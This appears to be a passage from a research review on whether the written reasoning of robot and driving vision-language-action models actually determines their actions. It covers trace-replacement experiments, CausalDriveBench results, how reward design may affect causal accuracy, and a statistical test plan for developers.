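With the same wrong instruction, the correct trace raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points (95% interval 31.7 to 63.8). Success rose on all ten tasks. The chance of that would be 1 in 1,024 if the trace had no effect and each task were equally likely to go up or down. A trace that only restated the image could not have helped, because the image is compatible with all ten goals.

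However, the recovery was incomplete. Before the run, the researchers predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below the normal rate, but it was 38.0 points below. They also did not test the wrong instruction with an empty trace, so some of the gain may come from removing the wrong text rather than from supplying the right one.

Swapping names in the trace alone lowered the score by 20.8 points, although the instruction was still correct. Anyone who can edit the trace can therefore disrupt the arm's behaviour as well as correct it. In five of these attempts that the researchers examined closely, the arm acted on the wrong object in the two where that object was in the scene, and completed the right task in the three where it was not.

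*CausalDriveBench*, a benchmark of causal reasoning in driving, reports the opposite result for Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, a car is accelerating through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reason with five others: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, speed up, turn left, and turn right. The planned path stayed the same. Even when they hid the camera images, the record of the car's motion, or both, the path did not vary with the reason. OpenREAD's path was also unaffected by the five reasons while the model had images, but began to follow them once the images were hidden.

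The result for Alpamayo 1.5 is hard to interpret without a further check. With the images and the motion record hidden, the reason was almost the only information left, yet it still made no difference to the movement. Either the action expert never uses the reason, or the inserted text did not reach the action expert.

An example from Karnik and colleagues makes the first possibility less likely. Alpamayo 1.5 was approaching a junction to turn left, where the light for traffic going straight was green but the left-turn arrow was yellow. The model gave the green light as its reason and planned to accelerate. When the researchers substituted a reason that cited the arrow, the model planned to slow to a stop, and the error of the best of six paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. This suggests that the text can affect the path, but the researchers chose the example as an illustration, so it is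 weak evidence of how often the text matters.

### Why the results conflict

Architecture explains part of the conflict. In DeepThinkVLA, a single decoder receives the image, the instruction and the trace together and produces ten actions at once. Alpamayo 1.5 has a separate action expert, and Orion, another driving model, gives its planner an internal summary instead of the written text. A longer route from text to action can lose more of the content. But a direct connection doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to use the reasoning. AutoVLA generates its path directly after its reasoning, in the same sequence, and the path still barely changes when the decision is swapped.

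DeepThinkVLA has produced both kinds of result. When Karnik and colleagues corrected its statements about whether it was holding an object, its success rate hardly changed. The model receives images from a wrist camera, so it could probably get that information from them. In the LIBERO-Goal test with a wrong instruction, the right object was named only in the trace.

The other LIBERO suites support this explanation. In an earlier run with correct instructions, swapping object names in the trace had these costs:

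| Suite | What the scene leaves open | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Ten different goals in one scene | 19.3 points |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to put on the plate | 6.2 points |
| LIBERO-Long | Very little, with nine scenes for ten tasks | 4.7 points |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object to put in the basket | 3.2 points |

The text mattered most where language alone sets the goal. This pattern comes from four suites, and *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* does not test it formally.

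A policy can even score well while making little use of language. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) tested the robot model π0.5 on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 94.5% of attempts when they reworded the instruction, but in only 24.8% when they changed the task itself. They point out that a policy can pass the rewording test by replaying nearly the same movements.

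In driving, the images and the car's recent motion often determine what the car does in the next few seconds. If it is already accelerating through a green light at an open junction, "keep lane, road clear" adds no useful information. Text should matter more where the scene allows two sensible manoeuvres, such as passing a parked van or waiting behind it. The junction with two signals was similar, since the image could support either reading.

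The experiments also measure different outcomes. Most of the driving tests compare single planned paths, whereas the LIBERO tests count completed tasks after up to 30 replacements of the trace. Wu, Matsushima and Ota argue that one step of written reasoning covers many short movements, so it only weakly influences the next movement. But if each of 30 replacements shifted the arm slightly in the same direction, the arm could still end up at a different object.

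The closed-loop driving results fit this account, because Karnik and colleagues reduced collisions by correcting the car's reasons throughout a drive. They measured this on 300 drives where the uncorrected car had strayed far from the recorded route, so a second run might have looked better by chance. But the corrected car also did better than a version that wrote four reasons and acted on the best one, which would have benefited from the same chance improvement.

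### Changing the scene

A model that obeys its text may still give the wrong cause. To test the cause, researchers can remove it from the images and let the model write a new reason and plan a new path. Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian at a crossing, and an image editor then removes the pedestrian:

| | Path changes | Path stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason changes** | Pass: both respond to the pedestrian | The text responds to the pedestrian, but the movement does not |
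| **Reason stays the same** | The movement responds, but the text is still about a pedestrian who is gone | Neither responds |

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* applies this test to 157 objects that Alpamayo 1.5 named as important, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. A shadow or the glow of a tail light could reveal the removed object, so the researchers chose an editor that also removes such traces. Five annotators gave the editor an average of 4.61 out of 5, and the researchers discarded scenes where signs of the object remained. Foutter and colleagues instead added hazards to real scenes.

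An unchanged path is not always a failure. If the light behind the pedestrian is red, the car should stop with or without the pedestrian. The test is therefore most informative when the named object is the only reason to slow down.

A robot or vehicle could pass this test even if its stated reason doesn't drive its movement, because a single hidden decision could change both the text and the path. Showing that the reason drives the movement also requires replacing the text and checking whether the path changes.

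### Asking what would have happened

*CausalDriveBench* asks models about changes to a scene without editing the images. It has 7,285 questions and 1,000 reference trajectories, all based on nuScenes recordings, and compares ten driving models with three general vision-language models. The benchmark sorts what the cameras show into three groups:

- An active object affects the car now. If it had been absent for the past two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or heading would be different. A green light that the car is driving through is active.
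- A dormant object has no effect yet, but one realistic move within half a second could give it one. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb is dormant.
- A distractor is visible but has no realistic way to affect the car in that time, like a van parked well off the road.

The questions follow computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal reasoning. Some ask what the car's behaviour is associated with, others ask what would change if the light turned red, and others ask whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Another group asks which objects are causes. For 1,000 of the questions about changed scenes, the model must also plan a path, so that its answer can be compared with that path.

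Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the causal labels, and human reviewers corrected them in 46% of the scenes. A later audit of 365 questions found three wrong answers. Two annotators agreed least about dormant objects, where they had to guess what a pedestrian was about to do. An AI agent planned the reference paths, so they show plausible responses to the changed scene rather than what a driver did. Programs rejected paths that hit something or left the road.

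The best model, NVIDIA's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Guessing would score 45.8%, because most questions are yes-or-no and the rest have four options. Four driving models did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo 1.5 with 36.9%.

A model that only lacked causal knowledge should score close to chance. A score well below chance suggests a systematic problem, which may lie in the answer format. The benchmark counts an answer as wrong if its program cannot find a "yes", a "no" or a letter in the text. Orion got none of the multiple-choice questions right, which the researchers blame on the format. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 66.4% on one type of yes-or-no question and 16.7% on another, a gap that could come from favoring one answer.

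Across the 13 models, causal accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.1) with trajectory error on the original scenes. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

The paths planned for changed scenes are more direct evidence. Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of tests, RecogDrive's in 89.0%, and Alpamayo 1.5's in 34.0%. However, Alpamayo 1.5's path clearly moved in the right direction in only 16.8% of tests, compared with 48.7% for WiseAD, the best result. Alpamayo 1.5 therefore seems to respond to a change described in its prompt, though usually badly, which makes it more puzzling that the five inserted reasons had no effect on it. Some of the changes in path may be random variation between samples.

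### Does an agreement reward weaken causal understanding?

*CausalDriveBench* also compares driving models with the general models they came from, and proposes that the design of the reward explains how much causal accuracy they lose:

| Driving model | General model's accuracy | Driving model's accuracy | Loss | What reinforcement learning rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 70.6% | 36.9% | 33.7 points | Reasons, agreement and movement |
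| RecogDrive | 62.9% | 54.3% | 8.7 points | Movement only, training only the planner |
| OpenREAD | 66.0% | 63.8% | 2.3 points | Answers, graded separately from movement |

The researchers propose that an agreement reward ties reasoning to movements common in training, so a model loses reward for reasoning about unusual possibilities, even when that reasoning is correct. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not retrain any model with a different reward, and the three models differ in far more than their rewards.

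RecogDrive's loss of 8.7 points shows why the losses are hard to attribute. Reinforcement learning did not change its language model, so the reward cannot have caused the loss. Earlier SFT may have caused it, but the comparison is also slightly mismatched, because RecogDrive was built on InternVL3-8B and the benchmark compares it with the newer InternVL-3.5-8B. If SFT can lower a score by several points, it may also account for much of Alpamayo 1.5's loss.

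The main text attributes the nine-point gap between UniDrive-VLA and OpenREAD, which share a base model, entirely to their reinforcement-learning rewards. But the appendix lists only three models trained with reinforcement learning, and UniDrive-VLA is not one of them, which further weakens the claim.

OpenREAD may have kept its ability to answer questions because its reward included answering them. NVIDIA's model card *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) confirms that Alpamayo 1.5 comes from Cosmos-Reason2, so that comparison uses the right model family. The card also gives a score of 74.2 on LingoQA, a set of driving questions that was part of the training data. Alpamayo 1.5 can evidently answer questions in a familiar form, and its low score on the benchmark may be partly due to the unfamiliar form of the questions there.

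A fair test would start from one SFT checkpoint, train some copies with the agreement reward and others without it, and give them all the same questions. Without that experiment, the agreement reward is only one of several possible causes.

### A test plan for one model

A developer who has trained a driving model with rewards for movement, reasons and agreement between the two needs to test that model to find out whether its reasons determine how the car moves. Figures from a related model can't replace this test. For example, NVIDIA's model card for Alpamayo 1.5 still lists a 37% gain in agreement from reinforcement learning, next to a leftover note to update the number for the 10-billion-parameter model.

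The developer needs about 400 recorded scenes that were not used in training. The images should settle the decision in 200 of them and leave it open in the other 200. To sort the scenes, the developer runs the model ten times on each candidate with filler in place of the reason. If the paths split between different manoeuvres, the images leave the decision open.

The developer writes down the pass threshold before running any tests. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* shows why this is useful. Without its prediction, readers might have taken a gain of 47.8 points as proof that the trace determines nearly everything.

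**Changes to the text.** Each scene gets six versions of the reason and five sampled paths per version, for a total of 12,000 paths. Generating them takes about 20 minutes at a tenth of a second per path, which is roughly the speed of Alpamayo-R1.

| Version of the reason | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, written normally | Serves as the baseline | – |
| The same reason, pasted back in | Paths vary no more than in ordinary runs | Pasting disturbs the model, so the other results are unreliable |
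| Paraphrase | Same manoeuvre | The model reacts to wording |
| Filler | Choices in open scenes become less consistent | The model does not need the content |
| Same decision, different cause | "Slow for the speed bump" no longer leads to a full stop | The stated cause has no effect |
| Opposite decision | The car follows the new text in most open scenes | The car does what it did before |

Results for the two groups of scenes should be reported separately. If a pedestrian is plainly on the crossing and the inserted text is "crossing clear", a car that brakes anyway fails the faithfulness test but does the safe thing.

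**Changes to the scene.** The developer chooses 100 scenes where only the object named in the reason requires the manoeuvre, and removes that object. In another 100, they remove an irrelevant object of similar size, which should change neither the reason nor the path. A program classifies the paths. A judge from a different model family than the one used in training checks whether the new reason still mentions the missing object, and people review 100 of its verdicts. If they agree with 90, the margin of error on that agreement rate is about 6 percentage points.

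**Closed-loop runs.** The developer then runs 900 simulated drives of 20 seconds each with the model's own reasons, 900 with paraphrases of them, and 900 with reasons from other scenes. If reasons from other scenes do not change the driving, the car is not using its reasons. Karnik and colleagues add a simple test of whether the car slows within about a second of writing that it will brake. For a robot arm, they check whether the fingers move at least 2 millimetres in the stated direction.

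If a share $p$ of $n$ scenes passes, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. When no scene shows an effect, the 95% upper limit on the true share of scenes with an effect is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$.

| Result | Scenes | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Path follows the new text in 60% | 200 | 53% to 67% |
| Path follows the new text in 60% | 20 | 39% to 81% |
| Path never follows the new text | 60 | 0% to 5% |
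| Path never follows the new text | 1 | 0% to 95% |

The last row applies to the five contradictory reasons given to Alpamayo 1.5. Even if a test finds no effect in one scene, the text could still affect the movement in most others.

Five paths from the same scene do not count as five independent results. If $m$ paths per scene have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

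With 200 scenes, five paths per scene and a correlation of 0.8 between paths in the same scene, the 1,000 paths carry about as much information as 238 independent ones. Adding scenes therefore helps more than sampling more paths per scene.

Changes in the rate of rare events take the largest samples to detect. In Karnik and colleagues' 300 difficult drives, collisions fell from 46 to 32, a drop of 4.7 percentage points. If the two sets of drives had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 5.4 points, so the drop could have been due to chance. Running both versions on the same drives usually narrows the margin. Even with 900 independent drives per condition and a collision rate of 5%, the margin is about 2 points.

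For a robot arm, the scene should allow several tasks, as in LIBERO-Goal, and the sample size should be counted in tasks. Ten tasks were enough to detect a gain of 47.8 points, but too few to test reliably whether a wrong instruction does more harm than a wrong trace, where the difference was 17.2 points.

These results all come from one trained model. To find out whether a particular reward caused them, the developer would have to repeat the tests on several models trained with that reward and several trained without it, each from a different random starting point.
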